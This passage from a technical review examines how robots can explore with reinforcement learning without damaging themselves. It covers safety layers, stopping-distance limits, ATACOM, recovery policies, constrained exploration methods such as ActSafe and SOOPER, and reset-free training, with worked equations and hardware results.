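or about 13°. If 0.05 s passes between the measurement and the start of braking, the joint travels another 0.075 rad, for a total of 0.30 rad. A layer that blocks forward commands only at the limit therefore acts 0.30 rad too late, and the joint hits its mechanical stop at full speed. Moving the limit inwards by 0.1 rad hardly helps. The delay uses up three quarters of that margin, and the joint still hits the stop at 1.41 rad/s.

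A better rule lowers the permitted speed as the joint gets closer to the limit. With a distance d left and a delay t, the highest speed from which the joint can still stop in time is

$$v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

This gives 1.5 rad/s at a distance of 0.30 rad, and 0.78 rad/s at 0.10 rad.

A torque limit can make stopping harder, because the motor also needs torque to brake. If the limit halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 rad/s², the joint in the example needs 0.525 rad to stop instead of 0.30 rad.

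### Trajectories that always include a way to stop

The method in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) accounts for stopping distance when choosing the robot's actions. It requires the joint limits, the shape and position of every obstacle, and a simulator of the robot.

Ten times a second, the learner chooses a number u between −1 and 1 for each joint. The method calculates the lowest and highest accelerations that respect the limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), both now and later. It then converts u into an acceleration within that range:

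$$a_{\text{next}} = a_{\min} + \frac{1+u}{2}(a_{\max} - a_{\min})$$

Close to a limit, the range might be −5 to −1 rad/s², so even the strongest forward command, u = 1, would slow the joint.

These ranges treat each joint separately, so they can't prevent two arms from colliding. The method therefore adds a braking movement to the proposed motion and simulates both. If the simulation shows no collision or excessive torque, the robot carries out the proposed motion. Otherwise it follows the braking movement from the previous check, which already passed its simulation.

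In a simulation of the two-armed humanoid ARMAR-6, a trained agent without the safety layer collided in 64.8% of episodes. Adding the layer after training removed the collisions, but the agent reached only 14.9 targets per episode instead of 18.6. An agent that trained with the layer reached 16.1, also without colliding. Kiemel and Kröger also ran a trained network on a physical KUKA arm. When they turned a monitor into its path, the arm braked before hitting it. Because the network was already trained, this did not test learning on hardware.

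### The nearest action that satisfies a prediction

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replace hand-written equations of motion with a prediction learned from data. Let c(s) be a measurement that must stay below C, such as how far a hand has moved towards a wall. A neural network estimates how strongly each part of the action a affects it:

$$c(s_{t+1}) \approx c(s_t) + g(s_t)^\top a$$

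If the prediction exceeds C, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back to C. When at most one constraint is active, the corrected action a* has a closed form:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top a + c(s_t) - C}{g^\top g}\right), \qquad a^* = a - \lambda g$$

Suppose the hand is at 0.90 m, the limit is 0.95 m, and g = (0.10, 0.05). The learner proposes a = (0.8, 0.4), which would move the hand 0.10 m, to 1.00 m. The formula gives λ = 0.05/0.0125 = 4 and a* = (0.4, 0.2). The corrected action moves the hand 0.05 m, to the limit.

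Dalal and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated ball and a simulated spaceship, and the agent never broke a limit in any of ten runs per task. Penalizing violations without the filter did not prevent them. But the filter first needed 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and an episode ended whenever the agent broke a limit. Collecting such data on a physical robot could cause the damage the filter is meant to prevent.

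The filter also checks only one step ahead. At 20 decisions a second, the joint in the stopping example moves 0.075 rad per step, so the filter would not react until the joint was 0.075 rad from its limit, which is far too late to stop it. Dalal and colleagues allowed for momentum by starting the corrections some distance before the real boundary.

A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. If h is the distance to the limit, the filter accepts only actions that satisfy

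$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h$$

so the joint can approach the limit no faster than κh. The choice of κ matters. With κ = 5 per second, the joint may still be moving at 1.5 rad/s when it is 0.30 rad away, but following the rule would then require braking at 7.5 rad/s², which is more than it can manage. With κ = 3.33, braking starts at 0.45 rad and never exceeds 5 rad/s².

### Restricting actions to the constraint surface

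ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes the set of actions from which the learner chooses. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0 and add a slack variable μ, which measures the room left:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0$$

The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, and the layer turns every action into a movement along it. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) compares this to a point that stays on a sphere as long as its velocity is tangent to the sphere. As μ shrinks, the layer scales down movement towards the limit until none remains.

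Liu and colleagues used the ATACOM safety layer while a physical KUKA arm learned air hockey. The arm's policy, trained in simulation, scored with 87% of its shots there but only 12% on the real table. After 3,000 real attempts over about 24 hours, with a second robot replacing the puck each time, it scored with 71%. In test rounds held every 500 attempts, the largest violation of a limit stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that a safety layer can allow a long period of learning on hardware, although the arm started with a trained policy and had no curiosity bonus.

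*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) tested the same layer on physical air hockey with Octo, a general-purpose robot policy. With the layer, the robot stayed within its limits throughout fine-tuning. Without it, the robot broke them heavily, and the violations grew with more training, even though all its training examples were safe. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) applies ATACOM to policies that turn images and language into actions, and calculates distances using virtual spheres that cover critical parts of the robot.

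ATACOM can also keep a robot near danger. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original version weakens movements away from a limit as well as towards it. Their correction weakens only movements towards the limit, and it made learning significantly faster in simulation. It could also let a curious robot leave the limit freely once the novelty there has faded.

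### Taking control before a fall

A legged robot may need several coordinated steps to avoid a fall, so correcting a single action is often not enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, a separate recovery policy. This policy took control when the robot's body was too high or too low, tilted more than 15°, or moved sideways or rolled too quickly. The designer therefore has to know which states come before a fall and have a controller that can rescue the robot from them.

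On the A1, the recovery policy was a conventional controller that the Google team had tuned in simulation. It kept control for one second at a time. The learner lost a point for every step the recovery policy was active.

| Task | Running time | Falls | Steps under recovery control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 min | 0 | 20% at first, near zero later |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% at first, then fewer |
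| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% later |

(The paper's summary gives a total of 115 minutes, but these times add up to 102. The exact number of falls comes from Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*.)

Several other methods could not complete even ten attempts on the robot without a fall. On the two-leg task, however, the robot still fell about once every seven minutes, even though it had already practised in simulation and the recovery policy was in control most of the time.

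An earlier takeover prevents more falls but limits how much the robot can learn. In a simulation of the larger Laikago robot, the strictest trigger reduced falls from 335 to 275 but also reduced the reward from 1,575 to 677. Combining safety layers can also interfere with recovery, because a PADA-style layer would slow the sudden torque changes that a recovery policy may need.

### What changes when the learner is curious?

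The learners in these experiments pursued task rewards. A curiosity bonus can also reward a robot for attempting actions that the safety layer blocks, because the result of a blocked action may be surprising. This happened on the iCub, where the agent kept returning to movements that MoBeE's protective forces blocked.

In the earlier one-joint example, the safety layer would prevent the impact but not remove the reward for attempting it. A blocked command would at first earn the same bonus as pushing against the mechanical stop, which is 25 times the bonus for free motion.

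If the layer always blocks the same command in the same state, the bonus fades, as it does at a regular stop. The bonus lasts longer when the layer uses information that the learner lacks, such as an obstacle map or the time left before a recovery policy returns control. Suppose the layer blocks a command to turn the joint by 0.05 rad half the time, and the learner can't predict when. The model's best prediction is 0.025 rad, which is wrong by 0.025 rad every time. The squared error stays at 0.000625, more than six times its level in free motion, and the robot can earn this bonus indefinitely.

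One remedy is to give the prediction model the command that the motors actually received. The model can then learn that a zero command produces no movement, so the correction is no longer surprising. This would not help with a count-based or RND bonus for unfamiliar states, which could still lead the robot to the edge of the permitted range.

The policy and the prediction model need different information. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that an on-policy method, which learns only from its current policy's actions, must record the action the policy proposed. A designer could therefore give the proposed action to the policy and the executed action to the prediction model. This is an inference from how the two parts learn, and it needs testing on a robot that uses curiosity-driven exploration.

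A safety layer can prevent every collision and still cause wear if the controller keeps pushing against it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe "chattering", in which the controller repeatedly tries to cross a limit and the filter stops it each time, so the robot oscillates. In a geared joint, these oscillations could repeatedly reverse the torque, so the layer would prevent acute damage but speed up wear.

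A safety layer may have to intervene more often as a learner improves, even if the learner has no curiosity bonus. In Kiemel and Kröger's tests on ARMAR-6 with a separate target for each arm, the layer intervened in 5.4% of a random agent's decisions and 7.0% of a trained agent's. For a four-armed version, the rate rose from 22.2% to 27.2%. The rate fell in most of their other set-ups, so the effect depends on the task.

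### Should the learner pay for corrections?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested a charge proportional to the squared size of each correction:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \alpha \lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. The agents trained with a filter also started each attempt from a state that the filter could keep safe.

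| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Rate of change of commands, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or charge | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

With a small penalty for each correction by the safety filter, the agent flew well only while the filter was correcting it. A penalty of 10 removed most of this dependence and made the commands much smoother, while lowering the score only slightly. All the agents still broke limits when the filter was off, so penalizing corrections does not remove the need for the filter.

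The team then flew policies trained in simulation on a physical Crazyflie drone, always with the filter on. Training with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 raised the score from 264 to 316, out of a possible 375. But an agent trained without a filter, and penalised only for breaking limits, scored 312 and gave smoother commands. The hardware results support penalising unsafe behaviour in some form, but give little reason to prefer penalising corrections over penalising broken limits.

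To discourage a curious robot from repeating blocked commands, the penalty for a correction must exceed the curiosity bonus. In the one-joint example, the first blocked command earns a bonus of 0.0025 and needs a correction of 0.05 rad, so a correction penalty with α = 1 cancels the bonus exactly. If the layer blocks half the attempts at random, the long-run bonus is 0.000625 and the average penalty is 0.00125, which discourages further attempts. Too high a correction penalty may keep the robot away from useful states near the limit, just as the impact penalty alone taught the simulated hand to avoid all contact.

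How a safety layer corrects an unsafe action may also matter. In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing the action worked better than moving it to the nearest safe one. The survey suggests that future filters could aim some distance inside the safe set instead of at its border. A curious robot would then also spend less time at the border, where novelty tends to be highest.

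### What a safety layer misses

A safety layer enforces only the limits it is given. Every voltage the learner could choose for the robot Leo was within the permitted range, yet the physical robot still broke gear teeth. To slow this kind of damage, a safety layer has to limit torque reversals or total load as well as the size of each command.

A safety layer can also miss objects that aren't in its model. Kiemel and Kröger's method assumes known, stationary obstacles, so it would not brake for a chair that someone had just pushed into the workspace. Moving obstacles are harder still. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, a robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns and had the same top speed as the robot. It reached the target without a collision in 90% of attempts when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, in 64% when it estimated the velocities from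 noisy positions, and in 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

A robot can also stay within every limit and still get stuck. Liu and colleagues note that ATACOM works one step at a time and may let a robot become trapped between objects. Methods that learn a safe set, such as *ActSafe* (2024), or that abort an attempt when a reset policy is unlikely to succeed, are designed to account for later steps.

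Errors in the safety layer's sensing or model can let a joint hit its stop. If the joint in the stopping example were one degree closer to its stop than the layer calculated, it would hit the stop at 0.42 rad/s, more than a quarter of its original speed. Leo's knee coupling can flex about one degree unnoticed. If the joint's brakes were 20% weaker than the model assumed, it would hit at 0.67 rad/s. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated air hockey, where overestimating the arm's top speed led to more violations.

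Wear makes these errors worse, because backlash grows and friction changes as the parts age. A stopping margin that protects a new robot may therefore be too small after weeks of exploration.

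## Can a robot explore only where it expects to stay safe?

A robot can limit its exploration to behaviour that it predicts will be safe if it starts with some behaviour that is already safe and can estimate how wrong its predictions might be. This constrained exploration builds the limit into the choice of what to explore, whereas a safety layer corrects one command at a time. Researchers have run such methods on a physical race car, a robot arm and a four-legged robot, but the published results include little detail about individual collisions and falls.

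### A budget for harm

The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a separate cost c, such as 1 for each collision. The robot then looks for the policy π that collects the largest bonus while its expected cost stays within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_{\text{curiosity}}(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

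Unlike a penalty in the reward, the limit holds however large the bonus is.

The limit applies to an average, however, so it still permits rare breakages. Suppose a bump costs 1, a broken leg costs 100, and the limit is 0.5 per attempt. A robot that bumps into something in every second attempt meets the limit. So does a robot that never bumps into anything but breaks a leg once in 200 attempts, because 100/200 is also 0.5. The second robot's chance of getting through 200 attempts intact is

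$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{200} \approx 37\%$$

Lowering the limit to 0.05 makes the breakage ten times rarer but does not rule it out.

Some benchmarks also set generous limits. *ActSafe* allows an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step attempt in its simulated navigation tasks. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, a robot can average 25 violations per attempt and still count as safe.

A limit on the average suits wear much better than acute damage, because a gear's life depends on the total load. If the limit let a robot use an average of 0.001 of a gear's life per hour, the gear would last about 1,000 hours on average, and gentler hours could make up for a rough one. The methods below limit tilt, speed, position or collisions, not gear fatigue.

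### Going only where there is a way back

A robot that only limits damage can still get stuck. A rover, for example, can roll unharmed into a smooth crater and then find the sides too steep to climb. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore also required that the robot be able to return from wherever it goes, with at least a chosen probability. This requirement, called returnability, rules out irreversible states even when they do no damage. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, place this work among methods that guarantee safety when there are few distinct states but need too much computation for complex problems.

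Returning is harder to guarantee when movements have random results. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, use three tests. A state must be safe in itself, the robot must be able to get back from it, and every place where the robot might end up on the way there must pass the first two tests. For the way back, they start with a home set S and a larger set I of states that look safe, and keep the states

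$$S \cup \{x \in I : \text{some action has } P(x' \in S) > 0 \text{ and } P(x' \in I) = 1\}$$

where x′ is the next state. The chosen action must have some chance of reaching home and no chance of leaving I. The algorithm repeats this step to find longer routes home, then removes any state from which a slip could lead somewhere without a route.

Suppose a rover's command to go home works 35% of the time, and otherwise the rover slides to a nearby spot where the command has the same chance of working. After ten tries, the rover has a 1.3% chance of still being away from home (0.65¹⁰), and that chance keeps shrinking with further tries, so the spot passes. If one slide in a hundred ended in a crater, the spot would fail.

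The rover also has to judge whether a state it has never visited is safe. Shinde and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ, which grows with distance from the data. A state counts as safe if

$$\mu + \beta\sigma \le q_{\max}$$

where β sets the degree of caution. The robot explores by measuring uncertain places inside its safe set that could show whether a promising place beyond it is safe too. This resembles curiosity, but directed at the boundary of safety and guided by a goal.

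The first test of the method used a simulated ground robot whose moves went as intended only 35% of the time. With an earlier method that ignored this randomness, the robot broke the safety limit in 65% of runs. With the new method, it reached the goal in every run without breaking the limit.

Their hardware test used a Franka arm with a spatula, which had to cross a table of Pringles cans without tipping any too far. The cans held rocks and packing foam, which gave them different weights and balance points that the robot did not know in advance. The arm pushed through both an easy layout and a crowded one without exceeding the tipping limit. An arm that went straight to the goal knocked cans over.

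The demonstration is encouraging, but two layouts are too few to estimate a failure rate. The straight-line comparison was weak because that robot took no precautions. The hardware version left out returnability, which is too hard to compute when positions vary continuously and objects move. The safety limit protected the cans but included no measure of the load on the arm.

### ActSafe, step by step

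*ActSafe* applies the same idea to whole policies, and uses a curiosity bonus to choose among them. It works as follows:

1. The robot starts with at least one policy that is known to keep the expected cost within the limit.
2. From its data, it learns a model of its own motion that also estimates the size of its errors. Every model within those error bars counts as plausible.
3. It calculates the cost of each policy under the worst plausible model. Only policies that stay within the limit even then belong to the safe set.
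4. Within that set, it runs the policy that it expects to pass through the most uncertain states and actions.
5. The new data shrink the error bars. The worst-case costs fall, more policies qualify, and the robot repeats the process.

After a fixed number of attempts, the robot stops exploring for its own sake and pursues the task reward within the safe set.

Suppose a legged robot can take short, medium or long steps, and its damage score must not exceed 1. The plausible models predict a score between 0.1 and 0.3 for short steps, between 0.2 and 0.8 for medium steps, and between 0 and 1.4 for long steps. Long steps are the most uncertain, but their worst case exceeds the limit, so the robot tries medium steps. The new data rule out some of the models, and the remaining ones predict between 0.3 and 0.9 for long steps, so the robot can now try long steps even though it has never taken one.

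OPAX (2023), an earlier method, also explores where its model is most uncertain, but it has no safety constraint, so in this example it would take long steps immediately.

The version of ActSafe for camera images uses an ensemble of neural networks. Their disagreement σ serves as the curiosity bonus and also raises the predicted cost:

$$\text{pessimistic cost} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big]$$

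The robot therefore seeks disagreement only until the added cost uses up its budget. The designer chooses λ by trial and error, so this version lacks the strict guarantee.

### What the guarantee assumes

The ActSafe theorem has two parts. With probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every attempt. And after enough attempts, the robot's policy is within ε of the best one that it could reach by expanding its safe set. Both parts depend on assumptions that a physical robot may not meet:

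| Assumption | How a physical robot strains it |
|---|---|
| A small change in state or action has a limited effect on motion and cost | A joint's speed can reverse almost instantly when it hits something |
| Random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution | A foot may either grip or slide, with little in between |
| The cost function is known | No exact formula predicts when a gear tooth will break |
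| At least one starting policy is safe | An arm can hold still, but a biped must already be able to balance |
| The error bars contain the true motion | Networks trained on free motion may all be wrong about an end stop |
| The robot's dynamics stay the same | Backlash grows as the gears wear |

The assumption about error bars is especially doubtful for a curious robot. At the end stop in the earlier one-joint example, the models may all make the same wrong prediction, so the pessimistic cost would add almost nothing just before the first impact. A Gaussian process is safer because its uncertainty grows with distance from the data, but it becomes impractical for camera images and large data sets.

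The theorem also guarantees safety only in terms of expected cost. In the example above, a robot that broke a leg once in 200 attempts could still meet the limit. In theory, no policy could meet a limit of zero, because Gaussian disturbances have no maximum size and every policy would therefore have some chance of causing harm.

The theorem also doesn't give a useful estimate of training time. The number of attempts it requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the length of an attempt, so doubling that length multiplies the number by at least 64.

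### ActSafe and OPAX in simulation

All the ActSafe experiments were run in simulation. In one, the robot was a pendulum that had to stay below 6 radians per second. Over ten attempts, ActSafe never broke this limit and still explored most of the permitted range. OPAX also covered the range but broke the limit, as did a version of ActSafe that used its average prediction instead of the worst case. That version differed from ActSafe only in how it treated uncertainty, so the comparison is direct evidence that pessimism helped keep the pendulum within the limit.

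In another test, a simulated humanoid with a ready-made walking policy had to cross a field of poles. Each pole hit or fall added 1 to the safety penalty. ActSafe had far fewer violations than OPAX and made similar progress. The walking policy already handled balance, so the test shows little about how a humanoid could learn to stand safely.

### Discovering skills on a physical robot dog

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* tests constrained exploration on a real robot. Its method, URSA (Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition), taught a Unitree A1 with 12 motorised joints to walk in many different ways. The team at Imperial College London collected five hours of data on the robot, which made 20 decisions a second.

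URSA describes a skill by the average of some features of the robot's movement. If the features were foot contacts, for example, one skill might keep the left feet on the ground 80% of the time and the right feet 30%. In the main experiment, a neural network learned a two-number description from the joint angles and the height of the body. The robot stored up to 4,096 such descriptions, discarding those most similar to their neighbours. Every 250 steps, it drew a new skill to practise.

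A world model, trained at the same time, generated predicted movements 15 steps (three quarters of a second) long, and the policy learned from these. This lets the robot learn more from each real step, which reduces the wear per skill.

For safety, the designers defined an upright score u and counted a state as safe if u was above 0.7. Every skill then had to satisfy

$$C(s,z) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_z}\Big[\sum_{i} \gamma^i c_{t+i}\Big] \le 0, \qquad c = 0.7 - u$$

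URSA enforces this with a learned weight that rises when a skill looks unsafe, so training focuses more on staying upright and less on speed and variety. It also doesn't store descriptions from unsafe states, so the robot doesn't try to practise lying on its side.

A skill can satisfy the constraint and still be unsafe at times, because the cost becomes negative whenever the robot is more upright than it needs to be. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a fully upright step counts as −0.3 and a step in the worst position as +0.7. Ignoring the discount, seven upright steps cancel three of the worst ones, so a skill could leave the robot on the floor 30% of the time and still satisfy C ≤ 0. This follows from the formula, but the team reports no such skill, and the reward makes one less likely because it also favours staying upright. A second version of URSA, with skills defined by forward speed and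 turning, prevents this cancellation by never letting the cost fall below zero.

In simulation, URSA covered a range of average joint angles four times as wide as the comparison methods did. The team then disabled joints or whole legs on the physical robot and let it search its repertoire for a gait that still worked. In three of the five tests, each based on two independent runs, URSA did better than a method that had learned only one way of walking.

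The study does not report the number of falls or human interventions during the five hours. The team also did not run URSA on the robot without the safety constraint, so it is unknown how many falls the constraint prevented. A person still had to carry the robot back whenever it left the training area.

The team lists several other limitations. A person defines the safe states, and learning them from data might work better in changing surroundings. The results depend heavily on which measurements describe a skill. Many skills also share similar gaits, so they can fail together when one leg stops working. URSA rewards forward movement rather than variety, and collects the different movements that turn up along the way. It is therefore good evidence that a robot can build a varied repertoire on hardware under a constraint, but weaker evidence about a robot that seeks novelty.

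### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues tested a curiosity bonus on hardware under a safety constraint. Their method, SOOPER, starts from a prior policy, a cautious but mediocre way of doing the task learned in a simulator or from old data. The learner acts freely until it might need the rest of its safety budget to recover, and then the prior policy takes over.

Before each action, the robot adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. It goes ahead only if

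$$\underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau}_{\text{cost so far}} + \gamma^t\, \underbrace{Q_c(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{action, then prior policy}} < d$$

Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 4, ignoring the discount. The model predicts a further cost of 3, and its uncertainty adds 2. The total is 9, so the robot may act. If the next action raises the predicted cost, including uncertainty, from 5 to 7, the total becomes 11 and the prior policy takes control.

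The recovery policy on the A1 took over in a similar way, but its triggers were fixed limits on posture and speed. SOOPER's trigger also depends on how much cost the robot has already accumulated and how uncertain the model is. A robot with most of its cost budget left can therefore visit places that the prior policy would avoid.

SOOPER adds a bonus for ensemble disagreement to the task reward, so it doesn't need ActSafe's separate exploration phase. The learner practises inside its model, where an imagined attempt ends as soon as the prior policy would step in. The learner then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned. A curious robot may trigger a safety layer repeatedly because the results are surprising. SOOPER should reduce this problem, because triggering the prior policy in an imagined attempt brings no further curiosity bonus. In simulation,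 the robot relied on the prior policy less and less as it learned, and its level of unsafe behaviour was high when the early endings were removed.

The guarantee requires a prior policy that is safe from the start, and many of its other assumptions match ActSafe's. The proof also discounts future costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision after 300 steps would count only about 5% as much as an immediate one, even if it did the same damage to the robot. Most of the reported simulation results use undiscounted totals, which are easier to interpret.

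Wendl and colleagues trained a physical remote-controlled race car that updated its controls 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its steering and position measurements. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repeats, the car learned to earn roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and its average safety penalty stayed within the limit throughout training.

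This is the most direct evidence in this group that a physical robot can explore with a curiosity bonus and respect a constraint. But the published curves show cost averaged over the five repeats, so the car may have touched a tyre even when the average was within the limit. A small car is also an easier case than a legged robot, since it can't fall over and can usually brake.

### How cautious should the robot be?

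A pessimistic robot may rule out behaviour it needs. On the pendulum, for example, ActSafe stayed safe but ended with a lower reward than the methods that broke the limit. Shinde and colleagues measured this trade-off in 425 simulated runs of a ground robot for each method. In one version, the robot lowered β by 1% whenever it found nowhere new to go, down to a minimum of 1.45.

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Broke the limit | Neither |
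|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores randomness | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Accounts for randomness, fixed caution | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| Accounts for randomness, relaxes when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

Relaxing the caution produced about 77 more successful runs and 13 more violations. The extra successes justify the extra violations if a violation means a spilled drink, but not if the robot is a rover that nobody can retrieve. Violations in this simulation stood for states such as tipping over or getting stuck. Shinde and colleagues suggest that the robot could report its current β to a person, who could then decide whether to accept the risk before the robot moves.

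Whether the robot pushes a given can depends on β. Suppose it predicts a tilt of 10°, with a standard deviation of 4°, and the limit is 18°. With β = 3, the worst case is 22°, so the robot leaves the can alone. With β = 1.45, it is 15.8°, so the robot pushes. If the errors are Gaussian, the tilt will exceed 18° in about 2.3% of such pushes. Over thirty independent pushes, the chance of exceeding the limit at least once is about 50%.

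A pessimistic robot may never find the best safe policy, however much data it collects. ActSafe's theorem guarantees only the best policy that the robot can reach by expanding its safe set from the starting policy. If running is safe but every gait between walking and running makes the robot stumble, the safe set may never grow far enough to include running. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's performance approaches that of the best safe policy, but their proof needs a prior policy that can take over in any state the robot reaches and keep it acceptably safe. A biped that is already stumbling may have no such policy.

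Caution can also speed up learning. In a simulated task, a cart had to swing a pole upright while staying near the centre of its track. ActSafe explored enough to solve the task in one million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also spent time in forbidden areas where there was nothing useful to find. A safety constraint helps in this way when the task can be solved inside the safe area, but it hinders learning when the solution lies outside.

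### Does the robot have to fail in order to learn what is unsafe?

A robot can only predict which actions are unsafe if it has some information about what makes them unsafe. The ActSafe theorem assumes the robot already has this information, in the form of a known cost function. In the experiments with camera images, the neural networks started with random weights and couldn't make useful predictions, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. At 20 decisions a second, that would be nearly three hours of unprotected movement on a physical robot. Leo typically lasted far less time than that when learning from scratch, even without a curiosity bonus.

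The data could come from a simulator, from a person guiding the robot, or from recordings of earlier work. With each of these, failures happen where they do less damage, but the robot's safety then depends on how closely the data match its real surroundings. In another ActSafe test, the agent trained in one simulation and then moved to a second with different motors and floor friction. Without pessimism, it sometimes exceeded the limit there.

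A robot can learn to avoid danger with fewer failures if it can measure the danger increasing before a failure happens. The arm among the Pringles cans could measure a tilt of 5° or 10° and learn which cans were unstable before any fell. But the tilt stayed at zero until the spatula touched a can, so Shinde and colleagues added a small penalty for being close to one, which gave the Gaussian process a gradual change to learn from. A robot that records only "broken" or "not broken" may have to break something before it can learn what to avoid.

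Gear wear is difficult for this reason. A tooth close to breaking may work almost as well as a new one, so the robot would have to estimate wear from a formula such as Leo's fatigue count. That formula greatly underestimated the life of the gearboxes in Meijdam's bench test, so a robot that treated its prediction as a hard limit would have stopped exploring with most of its gears' life unused.

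## Can a robot keep exploring without a person to reset it?

A robot can keep exploring for many hours without a person if it can undo the results of its actions. One physical robot hand practised this way for about 60 hours, and another spent half of its unattended training seeking novelty. Both worked in confined set-ups where the robot could not fall over. Longer runs also cause more wear, and no learned behaviour can undo it.

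### What resets cost

Suppose a legged robot falls once every two minutes of motion, and a person needs 30 seconds to stand it up again. Ten hours of motion then require 300 resets, which take

$$300 \times 30\ \text{s} = 9{,}000\ \text{s} = 2.5\ \text{hours}$$

The whole session lasts 12.5 hours, and the person has to stay nearby throughout because the next fall is only minutes away. Halving the number of falls would save 75 minutes of work, but the person still couldn't leave. The person could leave only if the robot could recover from every mistake by itself for long stretches.

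Simply leaving out the resets can stop the robot from learning. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Leave no Trace* with a simulated robot that had to catch a ball in a cup. Once the robot had caught the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it got too little practice at catching and failed when a test started with the ball below the cup.

### Learning to undo an attempt

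Leave No Trace trains two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy earns a reward for bringing the robot back to a state like the one it started in. The reset policy also learns a value, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which predicts how well the return will go if the robot takes action a in state s. The robot carries out an action of the forward policy only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

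Otherwise it aborts the attempt, and the reset policy takes over.

If a successful return earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the probability of getting back. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot would not step towards a ledge if it estimated only a 30% chance of returning. After more practice at returning, it might estimate 60% and take the step. The area open to exploration grows as the robot gets better at coming back. This resembles the returnability condition in constrained exploration, but it does not guarantee that the robot can return.

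The method reduced manual resets considerably, though Eysenbach and colleagues tested it only in simulation. An arm that pushed a puck eventually earned the same reward as with standard training but needed half as many manual resets. A two-legged runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward, probably because it wasted less time in places it could not leave. The standard method reset the robot after every attempt, even when it wasn't stuck, so part of the reduction came from dropping unnecessary resets. A test in a small grid world shows the effect of the aborts more directly, since raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing the learning.

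Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot must still visit a dangerous state, or a similar one, and need a manual reset before it can learn to avoid that state. They used an ensemble of networks to make the predictions more reliable in unfamiliar states, but the networks can still all be wrong in the states a curiosity bonus would lead the robot to visit.

The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad. Breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach, although a person can put the block back in seconds.

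### Using novelty in place of a reset

In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot should learn from varied starting states instead of always returning to the same one. In simulation, they trained a robot hand without resets to move an object to a target. The hand soon kept the object close to the target, so it got little practice with the object elsewhere and did badly in tests that started there. They used curiosity to give the hand more varied starting points.

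Their system, R3L, alternates between a forward policy and a "perturbation controller", which each control the robot for the same number of steps. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{forward}} = c_1\, r_{\text{goal}} + c_2\, r_{\text{RND}}, \qquad r_{\text{perturb}} = r_{\text{RND}}$$

Here $r_{\text{goal}}$ comes from a network that learns to distinguish 200 photographs of the finished task from the robot's own camera images, $r_{\text{RND}}$ is the random network distillation bonus, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between them. The perturbation controller's only reward is the curiosity bonus, $r_{\text{RND}}$.

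Suppose the forward policy keeps turning a valve to 0°. Images of the valve at 0° become familiar and bring almost no bonus, so the perturbation controller turns it to, say, 90°. The forward policy then has to practise from there. Once 90° is familiar too, the perturbation controller turns the valve to another angle.

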